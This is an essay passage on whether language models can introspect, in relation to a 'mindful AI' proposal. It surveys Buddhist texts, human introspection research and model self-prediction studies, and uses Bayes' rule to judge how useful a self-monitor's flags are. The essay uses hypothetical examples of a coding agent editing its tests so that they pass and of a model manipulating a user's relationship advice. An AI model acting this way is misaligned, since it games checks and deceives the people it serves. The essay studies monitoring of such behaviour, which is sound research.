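A language model that interprets its own written reasoning is in a similar position, except that anyone with the transcript can read what it wrote, whereas a person's inner speech is private. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* still counts some self-interpretation from text as introspection. When Google's Gemini ran at a low temperature, it described its recent responses as consistent and lacking unexpected elements, and concluded that its temperature was "relatively low". The temperature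 had shaped the text, and the text had led to the estimate. This causal link satisfies the paper's definition, but not that of Singh and colleagues, who also require privileged access. Asked the same question at a high temperature, Gemini denied that it directly had such a setting.

Transparency theories go further, because on these theories people often don't need evidence about themselves at all. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about international affairs and not about your mind. Alex Byrne turns this into a rule:

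> If *P*, believe that you believe that *P*.

Byrne compares his rule to the rule "if the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door". Following the doorbell rule can produce a false belief if the bell is faulty. Byrne's rule is much safer because a person who applies it has already concluded that *P*, so they are right that they believe *P* even if *P* is false.

A language model could do something similar. If a user asks whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, it can work out what the capital is and answer accordingly. The answer would depend on what the network had learned. A system therefore doesn't need an inner monitor that scans its network to describe beliefs like this one correctly.

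Transparency is less helpful for detecting the impulses a mindful system is supposed to catch. Byrne extends his approach to desires and intentions, and the simplest version for desire would be to move from "it would be good to go home now" to "I want to go home now". Someone trying to quit smoking who asks whether a cigarette would be good will answer no and miss the craving. A model could likewise consider whether manipulating a girlfriend is good, decide that it isn't, and report no inclination to suggest it, regardless of what was happening in its activations. The method is best at revealing a considered view, which harmful impulses often conflict with.

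A self-description can also become true because someone has stated it. Victoria McGeer compares this kind of self-knowledge to a driver's knowledge of where the car is going. A passenger has to work out the destination, but the driver can say "we're going to the beach" and then go there. Similarly, people who publicly call themselves committed vegetarians give themselves a reason to live up to the description. If GPT-4o writes that it is setting aside a manipulative impulse, the sentence may steer the rest of the answer away from manipulation. This would be a useful form of control, but it wouldn't show whether the impulse had existed.

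People probably use several of these methods. Eric Schwitzgebel compares introspection to taking in a poster at a conference, which people do with whatever abilities suit the occasion rather than with a special poster-reading faculty. He would still call a process introspective only if it were relatively directly sensitive to the state in question. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a single introspective faculty in a person or a model, and the premise is too strong if it requires one.

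### What the Buddhist texts ask of a meditator

The *Satipatthana Sutta* is an early Buddhist discourse on how to practise mindfulness. In Soma Thera's translation on Access to Insight, a monk "understands the consciousness with lust, as with lust" and the consciousness without lust as without it. He does the same for hate, ignorance and several other conditions. A later passage covers five hindrances to meditation, including sensuality, anger and doubt. The monk knows "I have sensuality" when it is present and "I have no sensuality" when it is absent. He also understands how it arises, how to abandon it and how to keep it from coming back.

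The pairs are important because following the instruction requires a monk's judgment to change when his mind does. If he thought "I have sensuality" every minute of the day, he would be right whenever he had it, but he wouldn't be following the instruction, because he would think the same thing when he didn't have it.

In *Perspectives on Satipaṭṭhāna*, Anālayo compares the Pali discourse with two parallel versions that survive in Chinese. The three lists of mental states differ somewhat, but all include lust, anger, delusion and distraction, each paired with its absence, as well as states that come from successful practice, such as concentration. Anālayo describes the meditator's task as distinguishing between opposite conditions.

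Anālayo also separates recognising a state from changing it. In the instructions for contemplating the mind, the meditator only has to recognise what is there. Overcoming an unwholesome state is the job of right effort, another part of the Buddhist path, and he calls honest recognition the indispensable basis for it. Another discourse illustrates how the two work together. Before his awakening, the future Buddha sorts his thoughts into those of sensual desire, ill will and harm and those free of them. He compares himself to a cowherd, who has to use a stick to keep the cows out of the fields while there are crops in them, but can just watch the cows from a distance after the harvest. The cowherd has to recognise whether there are crops in the fields to know when to use the stick.

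Another discourse gives five methods for dealing with unwholesome thoughts, to be tried in order. The first is to turn to something wholesome instead. If the thoughts keep coming, the meditator should consider how dangerous they are, and think of them as a well-dressed young person would think of a dead snake hung around their neck. To move on to the second method at the right time, the meditator has to know whether the first one worked.

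The texts call for the meditator to know the state of their mind, but they don't explain how this knowledge comes about, so they aren't committed to an inner sense. The *Satipatthana Sutta* even has the monk contemplate consciousness "externally" as well as "internally". Interpreters disagree about what "externally" means, but on one early reading, the monk should also be mindful of other people's minds, which he could know only through outward signs.

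The sustained, non-propositional meta-awareness that Dunne and colleagues describe might seem not to require access to one's own states, since it involves neither a judgment such as "this is a mind with lust" nor turning attention inward. The philosopher Franz Brentano made a similar distinction in the nineteenth century. Auguste Comte had argued that introspection was impossible because a thinker can't split in two, with one half reasoning and the other watching. Brentano agreed that paying full attention to one's own thinking would disturb it, but he thought we can perceive our thinking incidentally while attending to something else.

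This kind of awareness has to respond to differences in one's state, even though it requires no sentence about that state and no inward attention. According to Dunne and colleagues, it makes a meditator's feelings "available to explicit regulation". If attention felt equally vivid whether sharp or dull, the feeling would give the meditator nothing to regulate. The same applies to their example of a lucid dreamer who sees a full moon and has a continuing sense that it is part of a dream. If the dreamer had exactly the same sense while awake, it wouldn't help them tell whether they were dreaming.

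Dunne and colleagues also point out that not every Buddhist tradition calls for continued monitoring. Some practices aim for complete stability on a chosen object, which further monitoring would disrupt once the meditator has achieved it. So Laukkonen and colleagues are following only some styles of meditation when they ask GPT-4o for continuous awareness of its processes.

### When a monitor's signal is useful

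The monk, the lucid dreamer and the person with a word on the tip of their tongue all need a signal that varies with their state. Probability theory makes this requirement precise. Let *D* mean that a model's reasoning has drifted towards a harmful subgoal at a particular step, and let *F* mean that its monitor flags that step. Bayes' rule gives the probability of drift after a flag:

$$
P(D\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F\mid D)\,P(D)+P(F\mid \text{not }D)\,P(\text{not }D)}
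$$

If the monitor is equally likely to flag steps with and without drift, then *P*(*F* | *D*) and *P*(*F* | not *D*) are equal and cancel out in Bayes' theorem. This gives *P*(*D* | *F*) = *P*(*D*), so the flag doesn't change the probability of drift.

As a made-up example, suppose drift occurs in 2% of steps and the monitor flags 20% of those. In 10,000 steps, 200 will have drift and the monitor will flag 40 of them. How likely a flag is to be correct then depends on how often the monitor flags the other 9,800 steps.

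| False alarm rate | False alarms | All flags | Chance of drift after a flag | Chance of drift without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 138 | 29% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 980 | 1,020 | 4% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 2,000 | 2% | 2.0% |

With 1% false alarms, a flagged step has a 29% chance of drift, compared with 2% for steps overall. Most flags would still be wrong, but checking about 138 flagged steps would find 40 real problems, which may be well worth it. With 10% false alarms, the model would have to stop about 25 times for each problem it found. With 20%, it would have to stop 50 times, which is no better than checking steps at random.

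The monitor misses 160 of the 200 drifts in every row. Reducing false alarms makes a flag stronger evidence of drift but doesn't catch more of it. Even with the best monitor in the table, the absence of a flag only lowers the chance of drift from 2% to 1.6%.

The 40 correct flags could look impressive in a transcript in any of the three cases. In the last case, the model would correctly announce 40 times that it had noticed a harmful subgoal, but the announcements would contain no information. Someone would have to count the flags on steps where nothing was wrong to discover this.

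A system with an uninformative monitor can still behave better if it applies the same correction at every step. For example, telling a model to be kind in every answer might prevent some cruel ones without the model having to detect cruelty first. But this fixed policy works only when the correction does little damage to steps that were fine. It would fail if the correction were to abandon the current subgoal, because an agent that did this at every step would never finish anything.

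A flag also has to be specific enough to guide the correction. The crude threshold alarm that Singh and colleagues describe could justify a pause, but it wouldn't indicate whether the model should drop a subgoal, check a fact or reconsider its view of the user. For control, then, a system may not need to represent its state *as* a mental state, but it does need to distinguish between states that call for different responses.

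### Whether functional analogues are enough

If the goal is control, Laukkonen and colleagues are right that functional analogues of contemplative insight don't require subjective experience, because Bayes' rule applies whether or not the monitor feels anything.

The proposal's examples of functional analogues are flexible priors, which correspond to emptiness, and relational generative models, which correspond to non-duality. A prior is what a system assumes before it sees the evidence, and an engineer could make a system's priors permanently flexible. The system would then hold its beliefs loosely without having to identify which ones were too rigid. Mindfulness is harder to replace with a fixed design feature, because its function in the proposal is to detect biases and subgoals as they arise.

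The equation also doesn't specify where the flag comes from. For the coding agent that might edit its tests instead of fixing the program, a simple script could watch the test files and flag every edit. A separate program might read the agent's activations and warn it. Either could provide an informative signal even if the agent had no access to its own states. The premise that monitoring needs *introspective* access is therefore false if monitoring just means getting a useful warning.

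Relying on outside signals is a problem for Laukkonen and colleagues, however, because they argue for mindfulness on the grounds that they expect external oversight to fail. If a mindful system depends on an outside monitor to detect when it has drifted, that monitor may fail too. The script also comes too late, since they want the agent to notice the subgoal before touching the tests.

The model's own text could provide an earlier warning. If the agent writes "the easiest way to pass is to change the expected values", it can read that sentence and reconsider before acting. One might argue that this is all the access a language model needs. An inclination that never affects what the model writes or does can't hurt anyone, so a careful enough reader of its text and actions should eventually find every inclination that matters.

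An inclination can affect the text without being recognisable in it. A model inclined to keep the girlfriend in the relationship might give advice in which every sentence was reasonable but leave out the suggestion to let her go. Another model might write the same answer because it hadn't thought of that suggestion. A monitor that read only the text could not distinguish the two answers. A warning in these cases, or one that catches a subgoal before it appears in the text, has to draw on something besides the words.

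## What studies of people and meditators show about introspective accuracy

Mindful AI is modeled on human minds, so it matters how accurately people can observe their own minds. If mindfulness helps people whose introspection is often wrong, a language model may not need very accurate access to its states either. Psychologists have tested several kinds of introspection and found that people are much worse at some than at others.

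### Explaining one's own choices

The best-known evidence against introspection comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reports tests of whether people can tell what has influenced them. In one study, 52 passersby compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nearly all of them denied that position had mattered.

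They may have denied it to avoid looking silly, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Embarrassment is less likely to explain the results of another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then had to name a detergent. The word pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students said they liked the box or their mother used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all could still recall them.

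Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. Once they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which didn't help anyone solve the problem, yet all of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any role.

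Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause behaviour of that sort. If so, someone who wasn't there should give much the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application from a would-be crisis counsellor. They varied five details, including whether the applicant had superb grades and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and said how each detail had affected their ratings. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect their own judgment.

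| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. These figures are rough because each compares only five details. The readers were very accurate about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Both groups could rely on common ideas about what intelligence looks like. On the other three judgments, the readers could barely identify what had influenced them, and the observers made similar mistakes.

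Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report, however accurate, is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Singh and colleagues set a similar condition, privileged access, for language models.

In "Telling More Than We Can Know", Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they are having, and know more than observers do about their own emotions and plans. They point out that their participants had no coaching in introspection and answered only after the mental process was over, so the studies can't show that accurate reports are impossible.

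### Swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson's experiments mostly show that some people in a group misjudged the causes of their behavior, but not which people. For example, a student who claimed to have named the detergent Tide because of its box may have been right, since some students named Tide without having seen the word pairs meant to suggest it.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to detect errors in individuals' accounts of their own choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person made 15 choices. In three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person why they had chosen it.

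Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% when everything they said afterwards is counted. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. Researchers have replicated it in various domains, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014).

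Some explanations must have been confabulated, because they cited a feature that the chosen face didn't have. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding. So people's real choices sometimes influenced their explanations even when they didn't notice the swap. Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between explanations of real and swapped choices.

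Some participants may have noticed a swap and kept quiet. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports that people were more likely to mention the swap when the experimenter seemed unreliable. The detection rate therefore depends partly on the social situation.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether coaching helps people introspect accurately. They repeated the experiment with 30 students and added an interview after one of each student's three swapped choices. The interviewer kept the photograph face down and asked the student to recall the moment of choosing, picture the two faces again and describe what happened step by step. The interviewer asked "how" and never "why", because the researchers think "why" invites people to invent justifications.

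Students detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one. But the 80% includes swaps they identified only at the end of the experiment, in some cases after the researchers had revealed the trick. With an interview, students noticed about a third of the swaps as soon as they turned the photograph over, compared with about a tenth without one.

The interviews lasted between 17 and 45 minutes, while the ordinary explanations took a minute at most. The interviewed students repeatedly pictured the faces, which could have helped them remember which one they chose without helping them understand why. A fairer comparison would have used an equally long interview about the faces alone. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that Johansson's experimenter knew too, and that their own recordings show the interviewer never suggested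 what a face looked like.

Even if the interview caused all of the improvement, detecting a swap shows only that someone remembers the face. One student said they had imagined how the woman would react if they said hello. That may be how they chose, but noticing a swap doesn't confirm it.

### Describing a current experience

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks introspection is unreliable for much more than explaining choices. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), he argues that people make large mistakes about what they are experiencing right now, even when they reflect calmly and carefully.

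One of his examples is vision. Most people he asks say they see a fairly wide area clearly at any one moment, perhaps a square foot of their desk. But the eye picks up fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. Anyone can check this by staring straight ahead and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side. Most people are surprised how close to the centre the card has to be before they can read it.

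Schwitzgebel suspects that the mistake comes from how people check. When they ask themselves whether the stapler looks clear, their eyes move to it, and the same happens with the pen. Each answer is right, but they wrongly conclude that everything was clear at once. He admits that the card test measures what people can see, not what their experience is like. Researchers have no independent way to measure the experience, which makes his larger claim hard to prove or refute.

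He also describes sincerely looking for anger about having to do the dishes, finding none, and denying that he is angry. His wife can see the anger in his face, and he thinks she is usually right.

People do better at noticing that their minds have wandered, though they miss a lot. In some experiments, participants press a button whenever they notice their attention has left the task. In others, researchers interrupt them at intervals to ask what they were thinking about. Researchers often combine the two methods, because someone who rarely presses the button may be concentrating well or may be failing to notice lapses, and the interruptions, or probes, catch episodes the person hasn't reported. According to *The Neural Markers of Self-Caught and Probe-Caught Mind Wandering*, earlier studies suggest that people routinely fail to notice mind-wandering, at least for a while.

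*Mind-blanking* compares mind-wandering with moments when people seem to be thinking of nothing. In its experiment, people caught about four blank moments themselves for every one that researchers caught by interrupting them with a probe. In earlier studies of mind-wandering, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 to 1. The ratios depend partly on how often researchers interrupt, but the contrast suggests that people notice some lapses more easily than others.

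### Whether meditators are more accurate

Meditators often report greater awareness of their bodies. Researchers have most often tested this by asking people to detect their own heartbeats. *From Self-Esteem to Selflessness*, a review of mindfulness research, reports that meta-analyses have found no relationship between meditation and heartbeat detection.

A well-known 2008 study by Khalsa and colleagues is typical. As *Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence (S-ART)* describes it, the study compared non-meditators with Tibetan and Kundalini meditators who had more than 15 years of practice. Participants felt the pulse in their wrist and judged whether a series of tones was in time with it. The meditators were no more accurate on this test or on a similar one for the heartbeat. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* also reports no difference between 15 experienced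 meditators and 15 people who had never meditated, and *Psychophysiology of duration estimation in experienced mindfulness meditators and matched controls* reports none between 22 meditators and 22 matched controls.

*From Self-Esteem to Selflessness* describes an exception, a training study lasting up to nine months in which participants improved more than a control group in both heartbeat counting and emotional awareness. However, someone who knows roughly how fast their heart beats can give a good count without feeling the beats.

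Meditators usually practise watching their breath, sensations and thoughts, and *S-ART* suggests that heartbeat tasks may not measure the kind of awareness they develop. Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments*, that a common two-choice version of the task is a poor test of accuracy because people differ in how they judge whether a tone and a heartbeat coincide.

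Fox, Zakarauskas and colleagues (2012), in *Meditation Experience Predicts Introspective Accuracy*, tested a skill closer to what meditators practise. They studied 38 people whose meditation experience ranged from one hour to 15,000 hours. Each person did a body scan for about half an hour, moving their attention slowly around the body, and then rated how clear or intense the sensations had been in 20 regions. The researchers compared these ratings with published measurements of how sensitive each region is to touch and how much of the brain's touch area represents it.

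The average correlation between the ratings and the combined measurements was 0.44 for the nine most experienced meditators, compared with −0.11 for the nine least experienced. The experts gave their highest ratings to the lips, thumb and index finger, which are among the most sensitive regions, while the novices gave theirs to the back, abdomen and chest.

Fox and colleagues conclude that experienced meditators may be more accurate, but their result is open to an objection like Nisbett and Wilson's. Accuracy was scored against average measurements from other people, so anyone who had read a textbook on touch could have scored perfectly without introspecting. Experienced meditators may also have learned to expect stronger sensations in their fingers and faces. The novices may have reported accurately too, since after half an hour of sitting still they could well have felt their backs most.

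The study doesn't show that meditation caused the difference either. Fox and colleagues point out that people who are good at introspection may be more likely to keep meditating.

In *Reducing Choice-Blindness?*, Lachaud, Jacquet and Baratgin (2022) ran an online version of the swapped-photograph experiment. Experienced meditators were more likely than non-meditators to detect at least one of three swaps. They may have done so by paying closer attention to the photographs, which doesn't require knowing why they chose one.

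Meditators may also differ in how readily they report something. Mylius, Guendelman and colleagues (2024), in *Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity*, tested 31 expert meditators and 33 people who read regularly on a touch-detection task. Expertise affected response bias, a person's general readiness to say that they felt something. Anyone can detect more real touches by saying yes more often, but they will also report more touches that didn't happen.

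Trials that train people from scratch are better evidence about cause. *Investigating the protective effects of mindfulness-based attention training on mind wandering* pools several such trials, in which researchers interrupted participants to ask how aware they had been of where their attention was. Awareness did not improve significantly in the groups that received mindfulness training (a change of 0.12 standard deviations, *p* = 0.096), but it fell by 0.25 standard deviations in the untrained groups. The training may therefore have protected people's awareness without increasing it. These ratings are self-reports, with nothing to check them against.

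The clearest improvement came from training with feedback and not from meditation. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, participants repeatedly made a difficult visual judgment and said how confident they were. Over eight sessions, 29 people received feedback on their confidence and 32 received feedback only on their decisions. The researchers measured the results with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome over many answers:

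$$
\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-r_i)^2
$$

Here *c* is the person's confidence, from 0 to 1, and *r* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

The people who received feedback on their confidence improved more, and the improvement carried over to a memory test they hadn't trained on. They also became better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, so they didn't improve their scores just by sounding less sure about everything. By contrast, Baird and colleagues reported in 2014 that meditation training improved people's judgments about their own memory but not about their perception.

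### What this means for the objection

People don't have complete or infallible introspective access, so the objection to mindful AI can't require it. A meditator who notices only one daydream in three can still return to the breath when they notice it, and someone who knows which of their answers are unreliable can check those first. Language models might also benefit from partial access, if their false alarms weren't too frequent or harmful.

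A mind can have introspective access to some of its states but not others. The same person may notice that they have stopped reading but have no idea why they preferred one pair of stockings over another. Finding that a language model has access to one state would therefore provide little evidence about its access to others.

People can often check whether their attention has lapsed, which makes lapses easier to notice. A reader who suspects that their mind has wandered can look back and find that they don't remember the last paragraph. Checking why they chose something is much harder. In Nisbett and Wilson's example, an insomniac who blames stress sleeps well during the most stressful week of his life, but he can keep his theory by deciding that the stress must have exhausted him. This difference may help explain why confidence improved with feedback while people's explanations of their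 choices remain so poor.

This difference is awkward for Laukkonen and colleagues. Their simplest example, a meditator returning to the breath, relies on something people do fairly well. But they also want an AI system to catch hidden biases and goals that have taken over its reasoning, which requires knowing what drives its behaviour. People are worst at this kind of introspection, and better attention may not be enough to improve it. These studies also don't test the suggestion that non-attachment makes introspection less prone to confabulation.

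How sincere or detailed a report sounds is little help in judging its accuracy. Johansson's participants weren't trying to deceive anyone, yet they explained choices they had never made as confidently as choices they had made. Even if GPT-4o reported a manipulative impulse convincingly, its report would have to be more accurate than an observer's guess.

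## Tests of whether models know themselves better than an outsider does

In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, the outsiders were women who had never seen the job application. Outsiders to a language model can be much better informed, because researchers can show a second model everything the first one has read and written, and can even train it on the first one's past behaviour. A self-report is evidence of privileged access only if it is more accurate than such an outsider's account.

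The results of these tests depend heavily on the choice of outsider. Compared with an outsider who knows little about the model, almost any self-report looks like evidence of privileged access, and many of the disputes over these experiments are about whether the outsider had a fair chance.

### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model had to name the second character of the reply it would give if asked to continue a sentence beginning "Near the summits of Mount". Models also had to predict whether they would continue a number sequence with an even number, or pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers didn't let the models write out any reasoning before predicting, and they checked each prediction by giving the model the original question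 in a separate conversation.

Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model further on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on sets of questions it hadn't trained on. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could improve this much just by learning facts about itself from the examples. To rule that out, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples and asked it to predict the first model's behavior.

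| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. Giving GPT-4o more examples hardly helped, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

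Two further results are hard to explain by memorised facts. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, yet the trained models also became better at predicting how often they would give other answers. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its predictions partly shifted to match the new behaviour, although it had no new training in prediction. They matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

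The advantage disappeared on harder and more useful questions. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict if it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama's predictions about itself were right 74.5% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o's predictions about Llama, at 76.5%. Giving in to a doubtful user is much closer to the failings a mindful system should catch than failing to predict the second letter of "Fuji" is.

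Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by simulating themselves. Asked about the mountain, a model may work out "Fuji" in its middle layers and then extract the second letter, "u", in later layers. This would explain why the models fail with film reviews, which are too long to compute before writing the first word. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access, but not that it involves second-order representation. The model needs to represent Fuji and its spelling, but it doesn't need to represent "Fuji" as its own answer. This is similar to Byrne's rule for knowing one's beliefs, in which a person considers what is true of the world and concludes that they believe it.

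Self-simulation is also a poor analogue of mindfulness, because the model is trying out a question rather than observing something already under way. It might still be useful if it let a coding agent predict, before starting, that it would edit the tests. But that prediction concerns a long series of actions, and developers could learn the same thing by running the agent in a safe copy of its environment.

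Later tests of self-prediction have given mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were each trained on examples of their own behaviour and of the other's, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested models that could read a record of their own measured behaviour. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their later behaviour, while those of Claude Sonnet 4, which read the same records as an outside analyst, correlated at 0.28. The models were no better at using their own records than at using another model's.

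*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its answer helps someone else predict what it will do next. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of the models might have drawn on reasoning they had written beforehand, but the advantage also held for the Gemma 3 family, which does not write any such reasoning. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

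### When the outsider is a close relative

If a model predicts its own behavior better than another company's model does, the reason may be similarity rather than introspection, because a model is more similar to itself than to anything else. In the same way, someone's identical twin may be better than a stranger at guessing which film they will choose. The twin can't look into their mind, but can ask "What would I choose?" and often be right because the two have similar tastes.

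In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test that accounts for similarity between models. They used 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). Some differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

One of their experiments was about grammar. Take the sentences "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model's preference between two such sentences, *S*₁ and *S*₂, can be read directly from the probabilities it gives them:

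$$
\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)
$$

A positive number means the model is more likely to produce *S*₁. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model can introspect on its knowledge of grammar, its replies should match its own probabilities better than another model's, even when the two models are very similar.

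The models were good at grammar as measured by both their replies and their probabilities, so they evidently understood the question. But a model's replies often disagreed with its own probabilities about which sentence was better. Agreement between the two was about 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, and matched its own no better than similarity would predict. In the grammar experiment, a model's replies predicted its own probabilities significantly better than they predicted those of unrelated models, but not significantly better than they predicted those of a near twin. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, also found no evidence of privileged access.

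This weakens Binder and colleagues' result but doesn't overturn it. Song and colleagues tested models that had no training in self-prediction, and Binder and colleagues had already found that such models predict themselves badly. The most informative experiment would combine the two designs by training a model and a nearly identical model on the same facts about the first. If the second model predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself, similarity would be enough to explain the advantage.

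Such a result might help developers, who could then use a copy of a model to predict its behavior, but it would help less with mindfulness. A twin who shares my tastes can guess which film I will choose, but not whether my mind is wandering at this moment.

### Guessing the temperature

Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan, in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, consider two self-reports by Google's Gemini. In the first, Gemini described how it had written a short poem about elephants, including reading the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done that, and Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the description imitates what human writers say. In the second, Gemini estimated its own sampling temperature from its writing. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature causally influenced the estimate.

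Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply with a thought experiment in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever. The fever is causally linked to the report, but hardly anyone would call this introspection, since the experimenter could read the thermometer too.

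Under a stricter proposed definition, a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with full access to a network and unlimited computing power could reproduce anything the network does, so without it no self-report could be privileged.

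Their experiments used four GPT and Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2, and varied both the subject of the sentence and whether it should be factual or crazy. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*) than about elephants. Even when the temperature was clearly low or clearly high, neither the model that wrote the sentence nor the outside models judged it better than chance.

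So there was very little self-knowledge in these models to explain. The original Gemini models were no longer available, so Song and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on them, and Gemini's correct answer might have been luck.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. The stricter definition is more useful for a mindful AI, because Laukkonen and colleagues want self-monitoring to work where outside monitoring fails. But temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. The software applies it after the network has computed its scores for the next token, so the setting isn't among the activations. At best, a model could detect that the text contained words it had given low probability. Failure to detect temperature is therefore weak evidence about a model's access to states that the network does compute, such as a representation of manipulation.

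### Reporting trained habits and preferences

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to behave in a certain way without ever describing the behaviour. They then asked the models about themselves, with nothing in the conversation to hint at what they had learned. Models that had learned to take risky gambles described themselves as risk-seeking. Others that had learned to write code with security flaws would say "The code I write is insecure."

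Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used the same idea to test much more detailed self-knowledge. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each choosing between things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a condo. Every option had five attributes, and each character gave each attribute a random weight ω between −100 and 100. The character chose whichever option had the higher total:

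$$
\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i
$$

Here *oᵢ* is how much of an attribute the option has, on a common scale. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −80 and floor area 40, then, leaving aside the other three attributes, a condo that scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area totals −52. One that scores 0.2 and 0.3 totals −4, so Macbeth chooses it, even though it is smaller and has a lower ceiling.

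The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices but never showed the models the weights. They used each model's later choices to work out the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighting each attribute.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, using reports from the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |

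These results are impressive, given how badly Nisbett and Wilson's participants explained their choices. The models couldn't have guessed the weights using common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to hate high ceilings as to love them. They also couldn't have inferred the weights from earlier choices, because the conversation contained none. Extra training in self-report raised both correlations to about 0.75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80, so people can sometimes do well on this kind of task too.

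However, the outsider here was a model that had never seen the training examples. Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection excludes anything a model could derive from its training data, and anyone with the 5,000 choices and a statistics package could estimate Macbeth's weights. The experiment therefore shows that the models turned examples into accurate descriptions, but not that they knew something an outsider with the same examples couldn't.

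Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models introspected, and that training a model to act on certain weights might, as a side effect, have disposed it to report them.

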